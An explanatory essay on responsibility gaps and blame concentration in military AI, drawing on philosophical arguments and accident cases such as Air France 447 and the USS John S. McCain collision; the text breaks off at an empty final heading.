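# Blame Concentration and Responsibility Gaps in Military AI

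## Two worries about who answers for a military machine's error

When a weapon or targeting program contributes to unintended deaths, writers on military artificial intelligence (AI) fear two different failures in assigning responsibility. One is a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed for a harm, though it seems that someone should be. The other is blame concentration, in which one or a few people receive more blame or punishment than their share of control over the harm warrants. Neither failure requires recent AI, since armed forces have relied on automated aids to identify targets for decades.

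An invented case shows how both can arise. An army uses software that scores buildings by how closely the activity around them resembles activity at known military sites. One night it ranks a low concrete building as a probable supply depot because vans keep arriving there after dark. The officer on shift sees an aerial image and a confidence score, and must approve or reject the strike. The officer approves it in under a minute, and an aircraft bombs the building. It was a clinic, and the vans were ambulances. Other people shaped the strike without seeing the building. Engineers trained the software, officials tested and bought it, and a commander decided how many proposed targets the shift should clear in an hour. They are upstream actors, meaning people who design, buy, test, staff or set the pace of a system rather than operate it.

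One complaint about the clinic is that nobody can fairly be blamed. The officer could not have detected the software's mistake from the screen. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, argues that some machine errors are practically impossible for users to detect, and that it would be unreasonable to hold users responsible for the resulting harm. He finds it not entirely fair to blame the builders either, if they acted in good faith and nobody knew about the fault. People at every stage can offer similar excuses. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes designers who built only an early framework, quality-assurance staff who found that the system met its requirements, managers who relied on expert advice, and operators who point out that the system acted autonomously. The best-known military version of this complaint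 is the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument about fully autonomous weapons.

The opposite worry is that the officer will take all the blame. The officer's name is on the approval, the decision is time-stamped, and no other single act is as directly connected to the explosion. M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. Devitt (2022), writing about civilian deaths caused by teams of humans and AI, expects society to punish operators while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability.

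### Blameworthiness, blame, accountability and liability

Both complaints use the word "blame", and much of the confusion between them comes from running together four things that can come apart.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for deserving blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018): the person had enough control over the act, and the person was in the right state of knowledge about it. On one standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, control means that the person could have done otherwise. The officer at the clinic strike formally meets this condition, because the screen offered a way to reject. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, set a stricter condition, that the person could *practically* have chosen not to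 cause the harm. An officer who may reject any nomination, but who has under a minute for each and must defend every rejection to a superior, has less control than the screen suggests.

The knowledge condition is harder to apply. It may require awareness of what one is doing, what makes it wrong, its consequences and the alternatives. The officer knew that approval would destroy a building and probably kill the people inside, but did not know that they were patients and nurses, which is what made the strike wrong. Such ignorance normally excuses, but usually not when it is itself culpable. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier failure that produces culpable ignorance a "benighting act". Suppose the officer had a register of hospitals open on a second screen and did not look at it. On most views, the blame for not looking carries over to the strike. If the commander had instead removed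 the register to save time, the officer's ignorance would be innocent, and the benighting act would be the commander's.

Philosophers disagree about how far back this reasoning can go, and the answer affects how common responsibility gaps are. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, among others, hold that failing to look at the register is an act like any other, so the officer deserves blame for it only if he or she knew at the time that it was wrong. If the officer skipped the register out of habit, without a thought, ignorance excuses that failure too. On this strict view fair blame is rare everywhere, and a machine adds little to the problem. A looser standard asks only what the person could reasonably have foreseen. Devitt adopts this standard and distinguishes two kinds of unintended fault: recklessness, where a person foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it, and negligence, where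 a person does not consider harm that was probable. By the looser standard many more people in the clinic case may deserve blame, including the commander, who could have foreseen that checking would suffer when there was no time for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets out rival theories on which blame is a judgement, an emotion such as resentment, a change in a relationship or a form of protest. One objection to the first theory, useful for understanding military accidents, is that judging that someone deserves blame differs from blaming them. A criminal may recognise that a partner's crime was wrong and feel only admiration for the skill involved. People can also blame someone they know doesn't deserve it, as a government might blame the officer when it needs to explain an accident quickly.

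People can be held accountable without being blamed. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences must be possible, Bovens argues, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. If a board of inquiry summons and questions an officer and then finds no fault, accountability has worked. The actor can also be an organisation, so the same board could summon the office that bought the software. If the ministry publishes a candid technical report on the software but nobody has to appear before anyone, that is transparency, which Bovens considers necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

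Legal liability is narrower still, because it depends on the rules of a particular body of law. According to Porter and colleagues' summary, criminal liability in common-law countries generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. An officer who honestly mistook the clinic for a depot neither intended to bomb a clinic nor knew that they were doing so, so a prosecutor would have to argue recklessness. Civil liability for negligence requires that someone owed the victims a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the kind of harm the duty exists to prevent. Military superiors can also impose administrative sanctions without a criminal trial, such as a reprimand or removal from post, and these can end an officer's career even if no court would convict.

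Porter and colleagues argue that the software cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act differently, or legally liable, because no legal system treats it as a person. They hold that institutions can be both, though some philosophers reject this, arguing that an organisation cannot feel guilt.

### Who decides, the weapon or the officer

The program in the clinic case is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. States have not agreed on a single definition of autonomous weapons. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most cited definition comes from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive. Its criterion is whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an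 operator". An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, find that the two kinds of system differ mainly in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a clinic for a depot attacks it unless something prevents the attack, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does no damage until a person believes the output and acts on it. People make decisions in both cases, but with an autonomous weapon they decide earlier and in general terms, by setting the types of target, the area and the duration, so nobody may ever have considered that particular building.

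Whether a system is a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon can depend on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile system, which leaves the decision to fire with the operator in manual mode but engages the selected target by itself in "auto-fire" mode. An inquiry therefore has to establish how the crew was using the system when the error occurred.

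Responsibility gaps can arise with decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, because a human's approval of each strike guarantees only that there is somebody to blame. Holland Michel warns against assuming that a human in the loop ensures accountability, and suggests that responsibility may sometimes be harder to apportion when a human and a machine make a decision jointly than when a human decides to launch a fully autonomous weapon.

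Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, as the officer did. In research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen two hundred sound nominations has some reason to trust the next one. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

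The strength of automation bias in soldiers is less certain. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point ten aircraft to identify as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the identifying features hidden. In most rounds the cadets then received advice, right or wrong at random and labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They did so little more than half as often as 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing, a difference that had little effect on the public sample. This is some evidence that training helps. But the cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against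 52% for the public, and people who are right more often have less reason to switch. The participants also did not face a queue of real targets with a commander waiting for results.

Automation bias can be grounds for blaming the officer, who had a duty to check the machine's output and deferred to it instead. It can equally be grounds for blaming the upstream actors, because the bias is well documented, and anyone who pairs a usually accurate system with a very short review time can foresee that reviewers will defer to it. In the extreme case, the officer becomes a nominal approver, whose approval the procedure formally requires but who lacks the time, information or authority to judge the matter. Longo holds that such a supervisor does not close a responsibility gap, because real oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the facts, self-control and fitting intentions.

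### Deserving blame and receiving it

The clinic case began with two worries, one about a responsibility gap, which concerns who *deserves* blame, and one about blame concentration, which concerns who *receives* it. Any one person may deserve blame without receiving it, receive it without deserving it, do both, or do neither.

| | Receives blame | Receives no blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Deserves blame** | Fitting blame: the commander ruled out checking and loses the command | Escape: the commander ruled out checking and keeps the command |
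| **Does not deserve blame** | Scapegoating: the officer had no means of checking and loses the post | Fitting release: the officer had no means of checking and an inquiry clears them |

The same person cannot both escape deserved blame for an error and be scapegoated for it. But an incident involves many people, so the officer can be scapegoated while the commander, the procurement office and the manufacturer escape blame they deserve. Porter and colleagues regard this as a typical pattern, in which singling out the operator helps to hide the fault of people further up.

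People can also deserve blame to different degrees, which a table with four cells cannot show. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over when needed, had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, so she deserved some blame. But she alone was held criminally liable, because prosecutors did not charge the company despite its well-documented engineering failures. Blame concentration can therefore occur even when the person blamed is partly at fault, if that person also bears other people's shares of the blame.

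A responsibility gap in the strict sense means more than that the guilty escaped. It means that no one involved in the incident deserved blame, which puts everyone in the bottom row. Such a gap is hard to recognise from the outcome alone, because an incident after which nobody suffers any consequences looks the same whether nobody deserved them or several people did and avoided them. Punishing someone does not settle the matter either. If no one deserved blame for the clinic, a court martial of the officer leaves the gap unfilled and adds a scapegoat, so both worries can be right about the same strike.

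Telling these possibilities apart in a real incident requires answering four questions. The first is what each person controlled and knew at the time, including how much the machine did and how long anyone had to check it. The answer determines which row of the table applies, but hindsight easily distorts it, since everyone now knows that the building was a clinic. The second is who was investigated, because an inquiry that interviews only the crew will find only the crew's mistakes. The third is who was sanctioned and how. A letter of reprimand and a prison sentence both assign blame, but they differ greatly in severity, and Holland Michel considers a stern talking-to for a decision that killed several civilians a failure of accountability in itself. The fourth is whether anyone questioned the upstream actors who designed, bought, tested and staffed the system or set its pace, and whether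 any of them lost anything as a result.

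## The argument that no one can fairly be blamed

The philosophical case for a responsibility gap began with civilian machines. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias asked who is responsible for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. He argued that control ordinarily passes from maker to user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to explode.

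No manual can do this for a learning machine, because its rules change as it runs. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost. The manufacturer did not write the rule that the elevator was following and could not have predicted it. The elevator was not defective, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors in order to improve. Inspection would not have helped, because a neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights, and engineers can only infer from tests how it will behave. Matthias rejects the reply that makers can at least know the failure rate, because a statistic about elevators in general does not guarantee that this one will not make an error.

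Matthias believed that society could not do without such machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws to them. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) drew the opposite conclusion about weapons. His central example is an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine registers the surrender and attacks for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. In this case, he says, neither the programmers, nor the commander, nor the machine can justly bear it, so using such weapons is wrong.

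### Responsibility for every death in war

Sparrow's requirement belongs to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs how armies fight. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and that the rules protecting civilians would soon stop restraining anyone if courts could never find anyone to prosecute. But he accepts that war produces accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible for the casualties they cause. A single inexplicable error would not put the clinic software in that class.

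Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They use the example of a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But nobody is at fault for the deaths if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, and building it to withstand such floods would have wasted money better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level". It depends on the system's value, the cost of making it safer, how bad a failure would be and who would suffer from it. When engineers, regulators and users have all done what was needed to meet the tolerance level, the remaining failures are ones that morality did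 not require anyone to prevent. Simpson and Müller call these a "blameworthiness gap", which weapons could have too.

Unlike drivers on a bridge, civilians in a war zone have not agreed to the risk, and the benefit seems to go to the attacker's soldiers, who can now stay at home. Simpson and Müller answer that an army may use autonomous weapons only if a civilian's risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human force, and is also as low as technology allows. Civilians then gain from the change, even if the soldiers gain more.

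They test whether this is fair with arithmetic partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. That is objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the sake of the rest. Another policy removes the risk entirely for ten million people and halves it for the other ten million, which leaves 10 expected deaths. Nobody is worse off, so the people whose risk is only halved have little to complain about unless the same gain could have been split equally. Autonomous weapons would resemble the second policy if *r*₂ really is lower.

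Whether that condition can be met is an empirical question, and Simpson and Müller acknowledge that roboticists disagree about it. They agree with Sparrow that some civilians may die with nobody to blame, and deny only that this makes the weapon impermissible. The relatives may still be owed compensation. Similarly, on Simpson and Müller's view, a company that sells an anti-malarial drug known to cause hallucinations in a few patients may owe those patients compensation, even though it was right to sell the drug.

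### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers deserve blame. If they were careful, he thinks they have two excuses. They may have told the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. And if the system learns from experience, its choices may depend more on that experience than on its original programming. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

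The parallel with children can also support the view that someone is to blame. Sparrow himself compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but lack the maturity to deserve punishment. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for the killings by children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a dangerous task to someone unfit for it is negligence, as when an instructor hands a learner the car keys and stays at home. This argument is convincing when the people deploying a machine could tell that it was unfit, but less so when the machine passed every reasonable test and then failed in a way nobody had thought of.

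The commander's case is harder. Sparrow grants that if autonomous weapons were merely unpredictable, they would be like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the barrage is responsible for shells that miss their target. But he thinks a weapon that chooses its own targets is different in kind, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon, the greater the risk of blaming officers for decisions they did not control. Commanders might agree in advance to take responsibility, but that would not give them more control over the weapon.

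Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders control more than Sparrow allows. On his definition, a commander has control over an outcome if there is an order such that

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a drone ordered to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters and bombs them. The commander did not control that particular bombing, since in many similar situations the drone would have recognised the surrender. But the commander did control whether people in the region faced the risk of such a bombing, because they faced it only if the drone flew. On this view, the commander is responsible for the failure rate, which Matthias dismissed as no help in assigning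 responsibility.

Himmelreich limits the claim to commanders who had a real choice not to deploy the weapon, and he leaves aside what they knew. The responsibility he has in mind need not lead to blame, because it may consist of a duty to explain one's actions and perhaps to apologise. So a commander who accepted a small, well-tested risk for a good reason would have to answer for the soldiers' deaths without necessarily deserving blame for them. That fills a gap in accountability, but whether it fills the gap in blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable, and so on Simpson and Müller's tolerance level.

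### The machine, and doubts about the gap itself

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that only something that can fittingly be punished can be responsible, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could switch off, damage or destroy a drone, but a grieving relative would not accept that as justice. Building a machine that could suffer would not help, because it would be a moral person whose destruction in battle mattered as much as a soldier's death, which defeats the purpose of sending machines to war. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

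Some philosophers think the problem is a false one, a position Santoni de Sio and a co-author (2021) call "deflationism". Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to include new technological entities, which challenges Sparrow's claim about the machine. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain exactly when one occurs and why anyone should worry if it does.

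Himmelreich partly answers the question of when a responsibility gap exists. On his account, there is a gap only if a machine that can act but cannot bear responsibility does something, no person is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. A landslide therefore leaves no gap, even though no one is responsible for it. Sparrow's example of a machine that massacres surrendering soldiers meets the last condition, because a pilot who did the same would be a murderer. The clinic strike may not meet it, because a human analyst who studied the same vans with reasonable care and also mistook the building for a depot would have an excuse. In that case, the software's error would leave no gap either. The argument is therefore most persuasive for a machine that chooses to commit an atrocity, and much less persuasive for the misidentifications that military software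 is likely to produce.

### The retribution gap

Sparrow ends with a dilemma. Either nobody is held responsible for the deaths, which is unfair to the victims, or the army holds the commanding officer responsible, which is unfair to the officer. He treats blaming the officer as an injustice that an army might commit to avoid leaving nobody responsible, but he does not explain what would lead it to do so.

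In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher introduced the idea of a "retribution gap", which supplies a motive for blame. In Himmelreich's summary, people want retribution but can find no culpable wrongdoer, so the urge goes unsatisfied. While a responsibility gap concerns what people deserve, a retribution gap is a mismatch between what they deserve and what others want to do to them. It therefore has a psychological component, whose strength can vary from case to case.

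This mismatch is a reason to expect blame to be concentrated on a scapegoat. A strike that kills patients in their beds makes people angry, and learning that a program misread some vans does not make them less angry. Blaming the program does not satisfy them. If no person deserves the blame, they can either give up the wish to punish or find a substitute. The officer who approved the strike is a convenient substitute, because the officer is easy to identify, the decision is on record, and the officer's superiors can impose a penalty. Those superiors also have a motive to impose one, because punishing one officer may end the questions about how they bought and used the software.

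This prediction could be wrong. The anger may settle on a government or a manufacturer, or fade because the public never learns who was on shift.

### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

International criminal law produces a narrower version of the gap that does not depend on any theory of machine autonomy. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to direct attacks at civilians *intentionally*. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), cites a 2008 decision of the court to support the view that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent, so running a risk of hitting civilians is not enough. An accident involving military AI falls outside the definitions of war crimes when the people who developed and used it had neither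 intent nor knowledge. In the clinic case, the officer meant to destroy a depot, and the engineers and officials had never heard of the building, so none of them would be guilty of the crime of attacking civilians.

The same would be true if no software had been involved, and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller uses this to argue against the worry about autonomous weapons. In a 2023 article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he points out that a soldier commits no war crime by firing on a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank, or by launching a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. He argues that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons should concern us only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks machines will recognise targets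 more accurately and so make fewer mistakes.

Bo's 2025 reply to Heller accepts that the existing gap is real but disputes both the comparison and the conclusion. Armies mostly use AI together with people, so there is rarely a purely machine error to compare with a purely human one. People choose the training data and the target profiles, the software shapes what other people see, and an operator's mistake may be the inevitable result of earlier faults in the system. The figures needed for the comparison are also missing. An AI system's accuracy rate comes from a sample of test data and may not hold in a new war, and there are no adequate statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong.

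Bo's other objection is that Heller treats the existing gap as inevitable. Calling something a "mistake" can conceal a systemic failure. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. The analyst who estimates casualties feels the commander forced an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes the strike was within acceptable limits and based on good information. AI adds more layers to this process, and so more people who can blame somebody else.

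Heller has the better argument on the narrow question. If present law excuses honest human error, condemning a weapon merely because honest errors with it also go unpunished is inconsistent. But his reassurance depends on the weapons being as accurate as he expects, and a lower error rate per strike might not reduce the number of unpunished deaths if armies also carried out many more strikes. Bo is also right that the size of the gap is partly a choice, since states wrote the definitions of these crimes and can change them.

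Bo expects war crimes law to rely less on intent and more on whether the accused could foresee the risk of unintended harm. Because people increasingly supervise machines instead of acting themselves, prosecutors would also have to consider omissions, such as failing to stop an attack. Operators are the most exposed to both kinds of charge, and Bo asks whether courts will wrongly hold them responsible for knowingly taking unjustifiable risks. Programmers would be harder to convict, because a prosecutor would have to show that they caused an attack that happened years later and far away, and that they could have foreseen it. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system, so nobody knows how judges would divide the responsibility. Proposals for "war torts" would avoid the question of individual guilt by making states pay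 for the harm.

### When a person approves each strike

Most of this literature concerns weapons that attack without further human action, and many writers treat a human decision-maker as the remedy. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for prohibiting weapons that have neither, but would accept some that have one or the other under restrictive conditions. Sparrow also thought that human approval would avoid his dilemma, but only for a time, because fast combat and vulnerable communication links would push armies to do without it.

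Sparrow's argument does not directly apply to decision-support systems. It excused the commander because the machine had chosen the target, but in the clinic case a person chose it. Sparrow does, however, ask whether a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe is still responsible if the computer is wrong. Writing in the Australian defence publication The Forge in 2026, Carroll raises the same doubt about an operator who approves a strike under time pressure because the system reports high confidence. Any excuse for the pilot or the operator has to rest on their inability to check the machine's output. Matthias had already argued that humans cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or that handles too many variables too fast.

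Simpson's *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making* develops the point about information. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, and the move helped it win the game. Simpson expects military software to give similar advice, for instance to send a tank where infantry would normally go. A commander cannot tell from the advice itself whether it is brilliant or disastrous, and can rely only on the system's general record, which other people were responsible for establishing. Simpson concludes that a commander who uses an authorised system as directed is absolved from blame for the results, even when its advice was unsurprising. Responsibility moves to the people and institutions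 that authorised the system and regulate its use. In his view, some person or body is always responsible, although possibly no one is blameworthy.

This argument goes too far when applied to software that identifies targets. AlphaGo's move was surprising advice about what to do in a position that both players could see. The clinic software's output was a factual claim about a building, which an officer can often check with a hospital register, a telephone call or another hour of surveillance. An officer who ignored such checks, or a commander who removed them to save time, would still deserve blame, whoever had authorised the software. A responsibility gap would require that the officer had no way of discovering the error, that the commander had good reason to set that pace, and that the people who built, tested and bought the software had all met a proper standard. A strike could meet all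 these conditions, but the use of software does not by itself show that it did.

A weapon can act too fast for its operator to check what it does. Simpson imagines a future version of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which has to hit 1,000 targets within five seconds at a range of no more than 500 metres. The operator must hold down a button for it to keep firing. Formally, the operator approves every shot, but Simpson finds it highly dubious that they are responsible for any. He adds that a military might find this arrangement useful because it could hold the operator liable for an illegal strike and avoid responsibility as an institution. He calls this exploitative. The operator's innocence would not create a responsibility gap, since whoever designed the post could work out beforehand how much judgement a person can exercise in five seconds.

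## The argument that blame falls on the person nearest the machine

Simpson's imagined gunner, who holds down a button while the Phalanx fires, is likely to be blamed if something goes wrong. M. C. Elish argues that blame falls the same way in real accidents, often without anyone planning it. The idea grew out of a history of aircraft autopilots and car cruise control. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found that lawyers and regulators kept focusing on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work humans had done.

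Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation for being sound, at the expense of the nearest human operator. The operators in both of her main cases made serious mistakes, and Elish does not claim that such operators are faultless.

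### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. No instrument in the control room directly showed how much water was left in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that the reactor had too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

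Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down, and the control room's designers had left the operators to guess at the water level. A presidential commission described these wider problems, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

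Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost the usual automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of them pulled the nose up, although a stalling aircraft needs its nose lowered. The pilots could not feel each other's movements through the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning sounded again. French investigators listed the warnings and the pilots' training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of control. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace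 them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

### Why blame settles on the operator

Timing is part of the explanation. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, when reporters know who was at the controls but investigators have not yet worked out why the system failed. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, television stations repeatedly showed a video of the safety driver glancing down at her lap. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how the software had failed to recognise Herzberg, and that the car's factory-fitted safety features were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. By then the public had seen the driver's mistake on film, but nobody had filmed the earlier decision to disable those features.

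People also tend to presume that the machine works. When Airbus introduced its first computer-controlled airliner, one newspaper quoted an expert saying it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Certification supports this presumption. Under American rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

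Formal responsibility has stayed with the human operator even though control has moved to the machine. A US regulation, unchanged for decades, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. Elish cites research showing that people who mainly monitor a machine become less attentive and lose their manual skills. Automation therefore makes pilots worse at the task they are legally responsible for.

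Finally, blaming an individual can suit the institution. It can retrain or replace one operator, whereas a design failure may force it to modify every similar plant or aircraft and explain why it approved them. Early news coverage of Three Mile Island relied on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the federal regulator, two of which had their own decisions to defend. An individual can end up with the blame without anyone deliberately seeking a scapegoat. Elish thinks a moral crumple zone differs from ordinary scapegoating because it arises from how the system divides work between people and machines.

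She also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed rather than the operators. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. By the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

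Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Her evidence about blame comes largely from news coverage. Experiments can measure more directly whom people blame, and military disciplinary records show who lost rank, pay or a command. Writers have applied Elish's term to military cases such as the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A collision at sea in 2017 has an unusually full disciplinary record.

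### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The year before, the Navy had installed a touchscreen control system on the destroyer. The system, developed by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, needed fewer sailors than the old controls. The ship had no AI at the helm, and no machine chose its course. Miller, Rose and colleagues report in a 2019 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica that the touchscreen system had given more than 60 steering alerts that month, most of them quickly cleared. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, distrusted the system, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to check it.

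About 50 minutes before the collision, Sanchez ordered the steering into backup manual mode, as he often did in difficult waters. In normal mode, steering passes from one console to another only when the sailors at both consoles confirm the transfer. In backup mode, a sailor at another console can take control without the helmsman's agreement, so that the crew can still steer if an attack destroys the bridge.

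At 5:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to control both steering and speed. Bordeaux had steered the ship alone only six times before. Sanchez told him to keep the steering and hand speed control over to a sailor at the next console, known as the lee helm. Steering control moved there as well, and nobody noticed. Each screen showed which console had control, but only in a small box of green text. According to the US Navy's 2017 *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the rudder then moved to the centre. Bordeaux had been holding it slightly to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to turn left. When he tried the wheel and it did nothing, he reported that he had lost steering.

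The crew's attempts to recover made the turn worse. The handover had also separated the controls for the two propellers, so when the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left one. The right propeller kept its speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left. Pressing a red emergency button gave control of the steering to the station where it was pressed, but many of the crew believed that the button on the bridge sent control to a station at the stern. Sailors in both places pressed their buttons, and control moved between stations three times in 16 seconds. The tanker hit the destroyer's sleeping quarters a little over three minutes after Bordeaux's report. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

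Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler was responsible for training the sailors who steered. According to USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018), he told a court-martial that his own training was about an hour with an experienced helmsman, followed by reading the manuals. No other ship in the region had the system, and Butler said he had asked for technicians who never came. Several of the sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with different controls. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls Behind the Navy Worst Maritime* describes a Navy manual that did not fully explain how to split steering and speed between consoles in backup mode, and did not mention the on-screen button that made the two propellers work together.

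The Navy's 2017 report gave three causes: the crew lost track of the situation after making mistakes with the controls, they broke the international rules for avoiding collisions, and the sailors at the controls did not know the system well enough. In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency, instead gave the probable cause as "a lack of effective operational oversight of the destroyer by the US Navy", which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The crew's failure to follow emergency procedures and the use of backup mode were contributing factors. The board's 27 findings, listed in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, include that the design of the touchscreen controls made the operators' errors more likely. The board also found that the steering had never malfunctioned.

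### Who paid for the collision

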